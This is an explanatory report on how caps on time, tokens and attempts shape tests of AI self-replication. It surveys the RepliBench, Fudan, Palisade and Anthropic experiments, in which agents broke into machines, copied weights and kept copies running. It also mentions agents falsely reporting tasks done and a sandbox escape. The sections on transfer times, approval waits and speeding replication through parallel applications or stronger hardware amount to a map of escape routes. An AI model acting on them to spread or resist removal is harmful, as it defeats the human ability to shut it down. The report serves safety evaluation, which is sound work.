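# How time and token limits affect tests of AI self-replication

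## What is AI self-replication, and why are tests of it cut short?

AI self-replication is when an AI system starts a working copy of itself on other hardware without human help. It is a safety concern because a system that spreads by itself would be hard to stop. People would have to disable every copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Researchers test for this ability in closed laboratory set-ups and normally limit how long a test may run. A real attempt would have no such limit and could take days of setbacks and retries.

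The systems in question are agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and act in repeated steps towards a goal. The model is a large file of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training, and they determine what the model writes. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. At each step, the harness passes the model the record of the task so far, the model writes a command, and the harness runs the command and adds the result to the record.

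A working copy of an agent needs the weights, the harness and the prompt that sets the goal. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to a file system could copy the weights file and start a new instance. Commercial models cannot do this in a test, because the file is on the developer's servers and the agent only exchanges text with those servers. Air and colleagues therefore had Claude and GPT models copy Qwen, whose developer publishes its weights. Those runs measured the skills that replication needs, although the agents copied a different model from their own.

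### The four parts of replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into four parts. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, built 20 families of tasks around the division, with 86 tasks in all. They reached it by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works back from an event to the conditions it depends on. The parts, with example tasks from AISI's *RepliBench* summary, are these:

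- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies. In one task the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks.
- Obtaining the weights: getting the file out of the controlled environment that holds it. The tasks vary the strength of the security around it.
- Starting a copy: deploying the model and its harness on a new machine. In the hardest form, the copy must then be able to do the same.
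- Keeping it running, or persistence: keeping a copy running, or restoring it, despite faults and attempts to remove it. In one task the agent builds a system for controlling a network of machines to a fixed specification.

Only persistence has duration in its definition. Black and colleagues describe it as staying on the new hardware "for long periods". An afternoon's test can show that an agent can open an account, but not that a copy lasts a week. A short test can therefore only check the preparations, such as whether the agent built the control system correctly, and not whether the system would still be there days later.

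### Parts and whole, ability and inclination

RepliBench consists of component tests, which test each part of the sequence separately, whereas an end-to-end test covers the whole sequence in a single run. AISI concludes that a model that cannot do all the components probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do all of them may still fail at the whole sequence. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of four parts has only a 41% chance of completing all four, if the chances are independent.

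Unless the tree includes every route to self-replication, a model that fails the tasks may still be able to replicate. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine they were on, without anyone suggesting it. So for a model with published weights, failing the tasks on extracting guarded weights would rule out very little.

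Their own end-to-end test covered less than AISI's four parts. The agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy the weights and harness to it, and start the copy. That machine supplied the computing power, so the agent never had to pay for any. A run counted as a success once the copy answered requests, so the test did not measure persistence.

All of these tests measure whether models can replicate, not whether they are inclined to. The evidence on inclination is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts. The two may differ mainly in how much pressure a scenario can apply before an attempt no longer counts as spontaneous.

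In practice, a model's willingness to replicate affects tests of its ability, so its score depends partly on how the evaluator counts runs in which it was unwilling. The largest Qwen model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, and Air and colleagues left the refusals out of its success rate. AISI saw some models report a task as complete without having done anything, and others notice they were in a simulation and then refuse.

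### What evaluators limit, and why

A cap is a limit on a test run, set in tokens, steps, attempts or hours. A capped run is one that the evaluator stops at the cap, whether or not the agent has finished. AISI's *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the institute's test software Inspect, describes most kinds of cap. The details of a cap affect what it cuts off.

A token cap normally covers everything the model reads and writes. Since the model re-reads a growing record at every step, a long run can use much of its cap on reading. Evaluators can also count only the written tokens, or weight read and written tokens differently, so "five million tokens" may allow far more work under one rule than under another. A step cap limits the number of calls to the model, however long each step takes. A cap on attempts may limit how often an agent can submit an answer within one run, or how many fresh runs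 it gets. RepliBench counts attempts as fresh runs, and its main measure, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds.

Time limits count either clock time or working time. Inspect's definition of working time excludes waiting, for example for a busy model service. An agent can also use many hours but almost no tokens, for example by waiting overnight for a reply.

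The most obvious reason to cap a test is cost. Running an expensive model once through a single software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and teams repeat the run after each change to the model, prompt or harness. For long research and development tasks in mid-2026, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) puts the mean cost per task between $3.90 and $89.90, depending on the model. At those prices, ten attempts at each of RepliBench's 86 tasks (860 runs) would cost between about $3,400 and $77,000 per model, though replication tasks may cost more or less than research and development tasks.

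Evaluators also want to compare models, which requires matching limits. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range of inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. Hours are a poor measure for this because they depend on the speed of both the model and the test equipment, and a team of agents working in parallel uses more computation in an hour than one agent does. For these reasons, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measures long runs in tokens.

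Limits also stop agents that repeat themselves without making progress. AISI advises setting them because a model can get "stuck" on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and because a command can hang forever. Some evaluators check for repetition directly. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a second model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent, and otherwise allowed up to 999 submissions.

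The need to contain an agent is a stronger reason to use a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, than to cap the length of a test. A sandbox contains the agent, while a time limit only shortens the period in which the agent might find a gap in the sandbox. AISI ran RepliBench in a sandbox and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could. Escape is a real possibility, since Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a sandbox.

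These reasons are unrelated to how long replication takes, so a cap that suits a budget or a comparison may be far too short to show what a model can do. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities, partly because it does not maximise the compute they use during tests.

### Runs that stop before they finish

Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs of a replication test and stops any that are still going after four hours. By then, three agents have succeeded, two have given up and ended their own runs, and five are still working. The evaluator reports a success rate of 30%.

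That figure treats the last two groups alike, and standard practice encourages this. Inspect scores runs that hit a limit, but AISI notes that they are nearly always marked "incorrect". But the agents that gave up have an outcome, at least under the rules of this test. For the other five, the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than four hours, if it came at all.

Statisticians call an observation censored when it stops before the event of interest has occurred. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to token caps. If T is the length at which a response would finish by itself and C is the cap, the evaluator records the smaller of T and C and labels the response correct, incorrect or censored. The paper gives an example in which one small model was asked for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the right answer,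 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it hit the cap at 4,096 tokens, so it counts as censored rather than incorrect, because it had not yet given an answer.

Dropping the unfinished runs does not help either. In the replication example, it would leave three successes out of five, or 60%, but that rate describes only the runs that ended within four hours. The evaluator can safely say that, with unlimited time, between three and eight of the ten runs would have succeeded.

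The size of the gap varies a great deal in practice, as two sets of runs by McFadyen and colleagues illustrate. In both sets, the agents learned after each submission whether it was correct.

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |

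The failure rates on the two benchmarks are nearly the same, 34% and 31%, but the token cap accounts for well over a third of the failures on TerminalBench and about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Some caps hardly matter, such as the one in *Morpheus.AI* (2026), where agents had four hours to build computer models of living tissue. Only 4 of 225 runs of one AI model reached that limit, and none of the 375 runs of another did.

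A stopped run counts as censored in the usual sense only if the stop did not depend on how the run was going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accordingly treats runs that reach a preset step limit as censored, and excludes those that break down because the agent produced malformed output. The five unfinished replication runs qualify if the evaluator set the four-hour limit beforehand, but not if the evaluator watched the runs and ended those that looked hopeless.

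"Still working" is also a loose description, since it covers both an agent one command away from success and an agent that has been repeating the same failed command since the first hour. Some agents that are close to success may later get stuck in this way. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports that gains on security tasks shrank late in very long runs, while agents increasingly tried to stop or judged the task impossible.

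*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had 10 hours and 5 million tokens to build a cheap way of processing millions of records. The token cap stopped 21 of 60 runs, so the researchers repeated those 21 without the cut-off. On one task, detecting text written by AI, the mean score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 1 is perfect. On another, judging whether products fit a search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 0.198 to about 0.27. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs started from scratch and the agents' instructions still gave the old budget. Even so, the results suggest that a run stopped by the cap might have improved greatly with more tokens, or hardly at all.

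The three successful replication runs are unfinished too. Air and colleagues ran one chain in which each copy set up the next on a new machine, three times, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They ended the experiment while the last copy was still fully operational, so it is unknown how long it would have lasted. It is also unknown whether the copies in the three successful runs would have survived the week.

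Four days is 24 times as long as the four-hour test. What can we infer about a period that long from the five runs still going at hour four?

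## Where do replication tests stop, and what have they found?

What we can infer from an unfinished run depends on what stopped it and how far it had got. Four groups have run the main replication tests: AISI (with RepliBench), researchers at Fudan University, Palisade Research (in the experiment by Air and colleagues), and Anthropic. AISI capped the number of attempts, and the Fudan researchers capped the time. Some of Palisade's runs ended because the model could not hold any more text, which was not a deliberate cap.

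### Tests of the separate parts

RepliBench dates from 2025, and the models it tested are now old. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants are counted. AISI reports that the five strongest models did well at obtaining computing power, such as by navigating a cloud provider's website, but had more trouble starting copies and keeping them running.

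If attempts at a task are independent, an agent needs only a 7% chance of success on each one to reach a pass@10 of 50%. The measure therefore reflects some persistence, but only up to ten attempts. An agent with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and an 87% chance within a hundred. Outside a laboratory, the number of attempts would depend partly on whether anyone noticed the failures.

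Models have improved a great deal since RepliBench came out. Air and colleagues cite a later AISI finding that measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A single percentage does not show which parts of replication improved, including whether models got better at keeping a copy running, which was one of the weak areas in RepliBench.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

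The Fudan researchers tested the whole sequence, except the break-in, in one run. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, built agents from 32 models, most with published weights, and gave each agent ten trials. They told each agent to replicate itself as a new running instance on a second machine. The agent had to log in to an imitation of a cloud provider's sign-in service, copy its weights and harness to the new machine, install the software they needed and start both. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

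The test left out several hard steps. The researchers put the login details and the address of the sign-in service in the agent's instructions, so the agent didn't have to find, pay for or attack anything. The second machine was a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same physical server as the first. The container came with a suitable graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs large models. The agent still had to work out which software was missing, because the researchers deliberately left necessary items off the list of requirements.

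A trial ended when the agent reported that it had finished or when its time ran out. Models with more than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) had two hours, and smaller models had 40 minutes. But another passage in the paper gives the two-hour limit as an example for models above 70 billion parameters, so the limit for Qwen2.5-32B, one of the two most successful models, is unclear.

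Pan and colleagues set these limits mainly by how long the files take to copy. They also compare the limit to the time a human supervisor would take to notice that the AI is escaping. Detection time is a better reason for a cap than cost, because it concerns replication itself, but two hours is a short time to notice an intruder. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and a cap based on that figure would be 120 times as long.

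Eleven of the 32 systems replicated at least once, although the paper later gives the number as nine. Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest success rate, 70%. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its trials. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on related tasks and concluded that the risk was low. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests did not bring out the models' full abilities, but the companies had not published enough about their harnesses for anyone to check.

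Ten trials give only a rough success rate. In a December 2024 paper, the Fudan group reported 90% for Qwen2.5-72B and 50% for a Llama model. No system did better than 70% in the later study, so the same Qwen model scored at least 20 points lower, a drop that chance alone could produce in ten trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the earlier paper, points to gaps in its statistics and objects that the replication amounted to simple copying on the command line. In the later paper, the Fudan researchers stress that an agent must get the copy running, as well as copy the files, to pass.

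They also tried Qwen2.5-72B in harder conditions, with basic software missing, network ports in use or too little disk space, and it still replicated. In a single run, they told an agent to prevent anyone from killing its process. The agent set up a background program that restarted it as soon as the researchers killed it. This tested persistence through only one restart. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes a standard benchmark for replication, criticises earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and for giving too little weight to the limits a real agent would face on computing power, money and context.

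Anthropic's test also began with open machines, which anyone could access through a debugging connection without a password. In October 2026 the company published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on whether AI could spread across cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes eight machines in Google's cloud, each running software that imitates an Android device. The researchers planted an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), Anthropic left out the break-in on purpose because earlier work had already shown that small models can exploit security flaws.

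GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of reaching all eight runs from 28% to 99%. Reaching 39 of 40 machines overall is more convincing, although the machines were so alike that a method that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

None of the other open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) completed the sequence by itself. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the smaller ones could do individual steps but could not carry them out in sequence. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also replicated from end to end.

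However, GLM-5.2 did not copy its own weights. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitated devices, so it ran on a separate server. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundredth as many parameters. By the usual definition this is not self-replication, because the copies did not contain the model that made them. Switching off the server would presumably have stopped the spread. The fast server also removed much of the waiting. At the speed Anthropic measured on real TV boxes, a small model would need more than a day to set itself up on one device.

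In a related experiment, Anthropic let each generation of agents leave notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, succeeded at setting up a model on a new device 45% of the time in the first generation and as much as 84% of the time in later ones. A real agent with several days to work could also learn from its first failures. The Fudan and RepliBench results could not include this effect, because Pan and colleagues reset the environment before every trial and pass@10 is calculated as if attempts were independent.

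### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues made the agent break into another machine before it could copy anything. In most of their runs, as in the Fudan study, both machines were containers on one server. The target ran a web application with a single, fairly simple security flaw, and the instructions named the target. Over more than 1,000 runs, the researchers varied the flaw, the wording of the instructions and the harness, and recorded how far each agent got through eight milestones, four for the break-in followed by four for the copying.

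The strongest models improved quickly between releases. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37 (16%), and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36 (81%). GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their combined runs, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%). Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single graphics processor, was copying itself, unlike the Claude and GPT models, and succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%).

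These figures exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. The same change lowers the rate for Opus 4.6 only from 81% to about 72%. The rates that exclude refusals are a better measure of ability, but the rates that count them as failures are closer to what would happen if someone simply gave the model the task.

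The researchers describe no overall limit on hours or tokens, but their agents had a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The record of a long task can fill this window before the agent finishes, so the researchers split the job between two agents for the Qwen models. The first agent broke in and started the second, which began with an empty record and copied the model. Claude and GPT had enough room to do both parts in one session.

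In the chain that took 2 hours and 41 minutes, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each copy took about 54 minutes on average, and the researchers gave only one instruction, at the start. A single chain shows that three steps in a row are possible, but not how often they would succeed. If the model had succeeded one time in three at each step, as it did in the single-step runs, only about 4% of chains would have completed all three. The rate would be higher if failed agents could try again.

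### The caps and results side by side

| Study | Task | Cap | Attempts | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (AISI) | 86 tasks on separate parts of replication | Ten attempts per task | 10 per task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: pass@10 above 50% on 15 of 20 families |
| Pan and colleagues | Copy itself to an open machine | 2 hours or 40 minutes, depending on model size | 10 for each of 32 systems | 11 systems succeeded at least once; highest rate 70% |
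| Air and colleagues | Break into a machine and copy a model to it | No overall cap in the description of the method; context windows and transfer timeouts ended some runs | 25 to 85 per model at the first step, without refusals | Opus 4.6: 81%; GPT-5.4: 33%; Qwen3.6-27B: 33% |
| Anthropic | Spread across eight open, imitated devices | Not given in press accounts | 5 with GLM-5.2 | All eight machines in four trials, seven in one |

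The percentages in the last column measure different things. RepliBench's are pass@10 scores on parts of the sequence, while the Fudan and Palisade figures are for single attempts at making a working copy. Opus 4's 6% in Palisade's test would be about 44% as a pass@10 score, and GPT-5.4's 33% would be 98%.

### Which failures came from a cap?

The Fudan results do not show how many failed trials ran out of time and how many ended because the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. Some indirect evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who went through the records of several systems by hand and noted each obstacle, such as a failed command, and whether the agent overcame it. Llama3.3-70B overcame around 90% of its obstacles. Mistral-Nemo, which failed all ten trials, overcame only about half the share that Mistral-Large did, which suggests its main problem was skill. But weaker models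 also took more steps over each obstacle, and every step takes time, so a longer limit might have helped a little.

Air and colleagues state that when a run in Palisade's tests failed after the second agent had started, the usual cause was a full context window or a file transfer that timed out, rather than a lack of ability. Their milestone counts allow a rough estimate of how many runs this could apply to. The table covers the first step for the three Qwen models that succeeded at least once, without refusals.

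| Model | Runs | Never gained full control of the target | Gained control, but no second agent started | Failed after the second agent started | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 17 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| All three | 126 | 43 | 31 | 23 | 29 |

Even if limits caused all 23 late failures, they would account for only about a quarter of the 97 failures. If those 23 runs had succeeded, the overall success rate would have been 41% instead of 23%. This estimate assumes that limits played no part in the earlier failures, which the milestone counts cannot confirm. For example, an agent that never gained control may have filled its context window while trying.

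In the 31 runs where no second agent started, the first agent had already done the hard part of the break-in. It is not clear that more time would have helped, since the work stalled at the handover. Air and colleagues think a better harness might raise success at this step. They did not tune their harness or instructions for any particular open-weight model, so their success rates may be lower than they could be.

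The milestones show where Claude's runs failed but not why. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but finished copying the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 started the copied model in 26 of 37 runs, but the model answered in only 6 of them. Opus 4.6 failed in seven runs, and in five of those it had also started the copied model. When a copied model started but did not answer, a longer run would show whether it had crashed or was still loading a file of about 119 gigabytes.

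Press accounts of Anthropic's test do not explain why the fifth trial stopped at seven machines. Anthropic gave the smaller models a way to ask a larger model for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they could not make meaningful use of it. Extra hours would probably do little for an agent that does not know how to use the help available to it.

### The objection that the targets were too easy

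Critics of these studies have focused more on the successes than on the failures. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He considered the research valuable but expected the results to look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also argued that an agent sending 100 gigabytes through a network after every break-in would be very easy to notice.

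Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no web application firewall, no limits on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. The applications also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real applications rarely expose. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable graphics processors and enough disk space. The researchers did not test this search, but they think it is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

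They disagree with O'Reilly about how conspicuous the copying would be. They point out that large transfers are routine on systems that run AI models, and that one replication takes only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time to detect an intrusion is ten days. That median is weak evidence here because it covers intrusions in general, and many intruders try to avoid notice. The point about routine transfers is stronger, because an agent of this kind can only copy itself to machines with powerful graphics processors, where a 100-gigabyte file is least likely to stand out. O'Reilly is probably right about ordinary office networks, but few computers there could run the copy.

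Anthropic's test drew similar criticism. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), Michael Bailey objects that the network was an imitation, that the "exploit" was trivial and that "self-replicating" is the wrong name for what happened. Nolan quotes a further complaint from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, that Anthropic's own software launched the agents and told them to spread. That would be a serious flaw in a test of whether agents are inclined to spread, but a test of whether they are able to has to include the instruction.

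Anthropic agrees with its critics about the open connections. It calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success", quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). That description fits the devices and the network, but not necessarily the agent, because a stronger model or a better harness could do more under the same conditions.

Easy targets also make runs shorter. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per machine because each target had one simple flaw and nobody was defending it. The chain's time of 2 hours and 41 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long replication would take elsewhere. If a target took three hours to break into, an agent in the Fudan study would have run out of time before it copied any files.

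## Which parts of real replication take days?

A harder target would take longer to break into, but replication can take days even when nothing resists the agent. The agent spends some of that time thinking, which uses tokens because the model writes text, and the rest waiting for something outside the model, such as a file transfer or a cloud provider's decision on a new account. Waiting uses almost no tokens, so a token cap limits how much an agent can think but would let it wait for a week. A cap on clock time counts both thinking and waiting.

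### Copying the weights

Transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. A byte is eight bits, so 100 gigabytes is 800 gigabits, which takes 800 seconds at one gigabit per second.

| Size of file | 10 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 100 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
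| 1 TB | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

A small model compressed to run on a household device is roughly five gigabytes, and GLM-5.2 is more than a terabyte. The speed in the slowest column is typical of uploads from a poor home connection. In the Fudan study, both machines were on one server, so connection speed hardly mattered. Copying a 100-gigabyte model between them over a 100-megabit connection would have taken longer than the two-hour limit.

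These are minimum times because they assume that the transfer uses the whole connection and is never interrupted. O'Reilly's objection that large transfers are easy to notice also applies here. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* similarly reports Anthropic's point that an AI worm (a program that spreads by itself) has to trade speed against stealth. An agent trying to stay hidden might therefore have to copy more slowly than the connection allows. Copying could be faster if the new machine downloaded published weights from a public website, since home connections usually download faster than they upload.

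The agent needs only a few hundred tokens to start the transfer and check that it has finished, whatever the speed. A 22-hour transfer would use very little of a token cap, but a four-hour time limit would end the run before a fifth of the file had arrived.

### Thinking on slow and fast hardware

How fast an agent thinks depends mainly on the hardware that runs its model. Anthropic's researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Tom's Hardware reports a combined speed of 0.39 tokens per second, or about one short word every two and a half seconds. A hobbyist described in Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* ran a Gemma 4 model of the same size at more than 70 tokens per second on two discarded data-centre graphics cards, which sell for about $437 a pair.

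| Hardware | Tokens per second | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Tokens written in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 linked TV boxes | 0.39 | 3 days | 5,600 |
| A server at an assumed speed | 50 | 33 minutes | 720,000 |
| Two used V100 graphics cards | 70 | 24 minutes | 1,000,000 |

Anthropic based its time estimates on the speed of the TV boxes and the number of tokens its agents had needed to set up a working model on a new device. According to Tom's Hardware, the estimates were 71 to 150 hours for Gemma and 28 to 51 hours for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The Gemma estimate implies about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per device.

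In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study that included the eight-machine test, Zhou and Freeman (2026) therefore expect a "doubling time of days" for such a system. This is a projection, because the agent's model ran on a fast server in that test. The estimate may also be too short. If each attempt takes 28 hours, whether or not it succeeds, Qwen's 45% success rate in the first generation raises the average to 62 hours per working device. At the 84% it reached with notes from earlier generations, the average would be 33 hours.

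### Why tokens do not convert into hours

The 100,000 tokens in the table are only those the model writes. Most token caps also count the record it re-reads at every step, and these re-read tokens soon outnumber the written ones.

Suppose that an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model writes 200 of them and a tool returns the other 800. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 3,000 at the next, and so on. After n steps it has read

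2,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

After 100 steps, the agent has read 5.15 million tokens and written 20,000. At 50 tokens per second, the writing takes less than seven minutes. Total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the token cap gives this agent only about 40% more steps. The growth is slower if the harness uses context compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary.

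*FlowPlan* (2026), a study of how to make coding agents cheaper, describes the same pattern. It adds that caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of earlier text, lowers the price of re-reading but not the token count. The count is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. For a given model and problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Token use also didn't closely match experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. Among the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

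Reading adds much less to a model's response time than to its token count, at least on a commercial service. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports that response time depends on the tokens a model writes rather than those it reads, and found a median of 4.23 seconds across 50 calls to a small Claude model. On a TV box, reading new text could also be slow.

Tools take time too, and studies disagree on how much:

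- *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71% to 98% of agents' running time to the model, which leaves little for tools.
- *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) gives tools 13% to 48%, and reports that the slowest tool calls took orders of magnitude longer than typical ones.
- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives tools 54% to 73%, in tests with a limit on clock time. The limit therefore mostly restricted how much code the agents could run.

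The most likely explanation is that the agents were doing different work. Looking up a web page takes about a second, while running a large program can take an hour. Replication is probably near the top of this range, because the agent has to copy very large files, install software and load a model into memory.

The open models in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* took between six and seven steps per minute. At six steps per minute, the 100-step run in the example would last 17 minutes. A cap of five million tokens would stop it at about that point, but a four-hour cap would allow 1,440 steps. On the TV boxes, writing 20,000 tokens would take 14 hours, so the four-hour cap would stop the agent first, after about 28 steps, when it had used less than a tenth of its five million tokens. If an evaluator reports only one of the two limits, readers can't tell how much work the agent had time for.

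### Waits that faster computers cannot shorten

When people are involved, waiting for them can take up most of the time. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that in real sessions with coding agents, waiting for the user's next message took 92.3% of the time, while the model's writing took 3.3% and tools 4.8%. Even when each pause is counted as at most one hour, waiting for the user took 64.3%.

A replicating agent may have to wait for a decision from a bank or a cloud provider, even though it has no user to wait for. In RepliBench, AISI simulated an identity check for which the agent had to submit a selfie and a matching photo of a false identity document. Every model failed in 2025, though AISI expected better image generators to change that soon. A more convincing forgery would raise the chance of approval, but the agent would still have to wait for the answer. A real provider may have staff review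 the application, whereas a simulated service can reply at once.

None of the four main replication studies measured how long a real approval takes, so any figure here is an assumption. If each provider took one day to review an application and accepted one in four, an agent that applied to one provider after another would wait four days on average. In a test that used such providers and stopped after four hours, every run would fail because of the review time, however capable the agent was.

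Steps that the agent has completed can also come undone over time. A login that expires after 12 hours works throughout a four-hour test, but an agent that runs for four days has to renew it seven times. A provider that bills monthly will not charge during either run, but will switch the machine off later if nobody pays. Machines also restart for updates, and their owners reclaim them or reinstall the software. Each repair may take few tokens, but the agent or a program it left behind has to be running to notice the fault.

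### Why a short test cannot observe long survival

A four-hour test can measure at most four hours of a copy's persistence. Whether the copy lasts four days depends largely on events after the test, such as an administrator reading a security alert on Monday morning.

Mirai, an older kind of malware, turned devices such as home routers and security cameras into a remotely controlled network. Figures on its removal show how much the length of a test can matter. Internet providers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days by quarantining infected homes, compared with 74% when customers received no notification, according to Anthropic's researchers in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*.

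If the infections disappeared at a constant rate, quarantine removed about one in six of those remaining each day. The table shows what an observer would see at each rate.

| | Cleared in 14 days | Cleared in 4 hours | Cleared in 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| With quarantine | 92% | 3% | 51% |
| Without notification | 74% | 2% | 32% |

An evaluator watching ten infected devices for four hours would most likely see no losses at either rate. After four days, about half would be gone at one rate and a third at the other. Real removals are unlikely to be this regular, because some owners restart a device the same evening and others never do. An AI agent might repair or hide itself better than Mirai did, or attract attention sooner by filling a cheap device's memory.

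Losses matter sooner when a model is spread over several machines. At the quarantine rate, a group of 15 TV boxes would lose two or three on its first day. Set-up takes 71 to 150 hours, so the agent would have to keep replacing boxes before it finished a single copy.

Evaluators can bring some of these events forward by restarting the machine, cancelling a login or killing the agent's process within the first hour, as the Fudan researchers did once. This shows whether the agent can recover from a particular fault, but not how soon a real defender would notice the copy or how the agent would deal with faults that nobody thought to include.

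### How days could shrink to hours

Multi-day tests may be unnecessary, because many of these delays come from slow hardware or from doing things one at a time. Gemma's 71 to 150 hours of writing would take 24 to 50 minutes on the two used graphics cards. In Palisade Research's chain, which ran on rented machines with powerful processors, each copy took less than an hour. An agent that can reach such hardware may never face the delays of the TV boxes, but it has to find the hardware first, and owners are likely to guard it better than TV boxes.

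Parallel work saves time too. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years of work, even at the fastest estimate of 28 hours each. If 100,000 agents worked at once, they would finish in 23 days. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* also reports that a slow network could keep growing if its devices infected enough others.

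The waits for approval overlap in the same way. If each provider has a one-in-four chance of accepting an agent and takes a day to decide, applying to one at a time would take four days on average. An agent that applied to ten at once would have a 94% chance of at least one acceptance after a day. This assumes that the decisions are independent. If the providers use the same identity-checking company, an agent rejected by one would probably be rejected by all ten.

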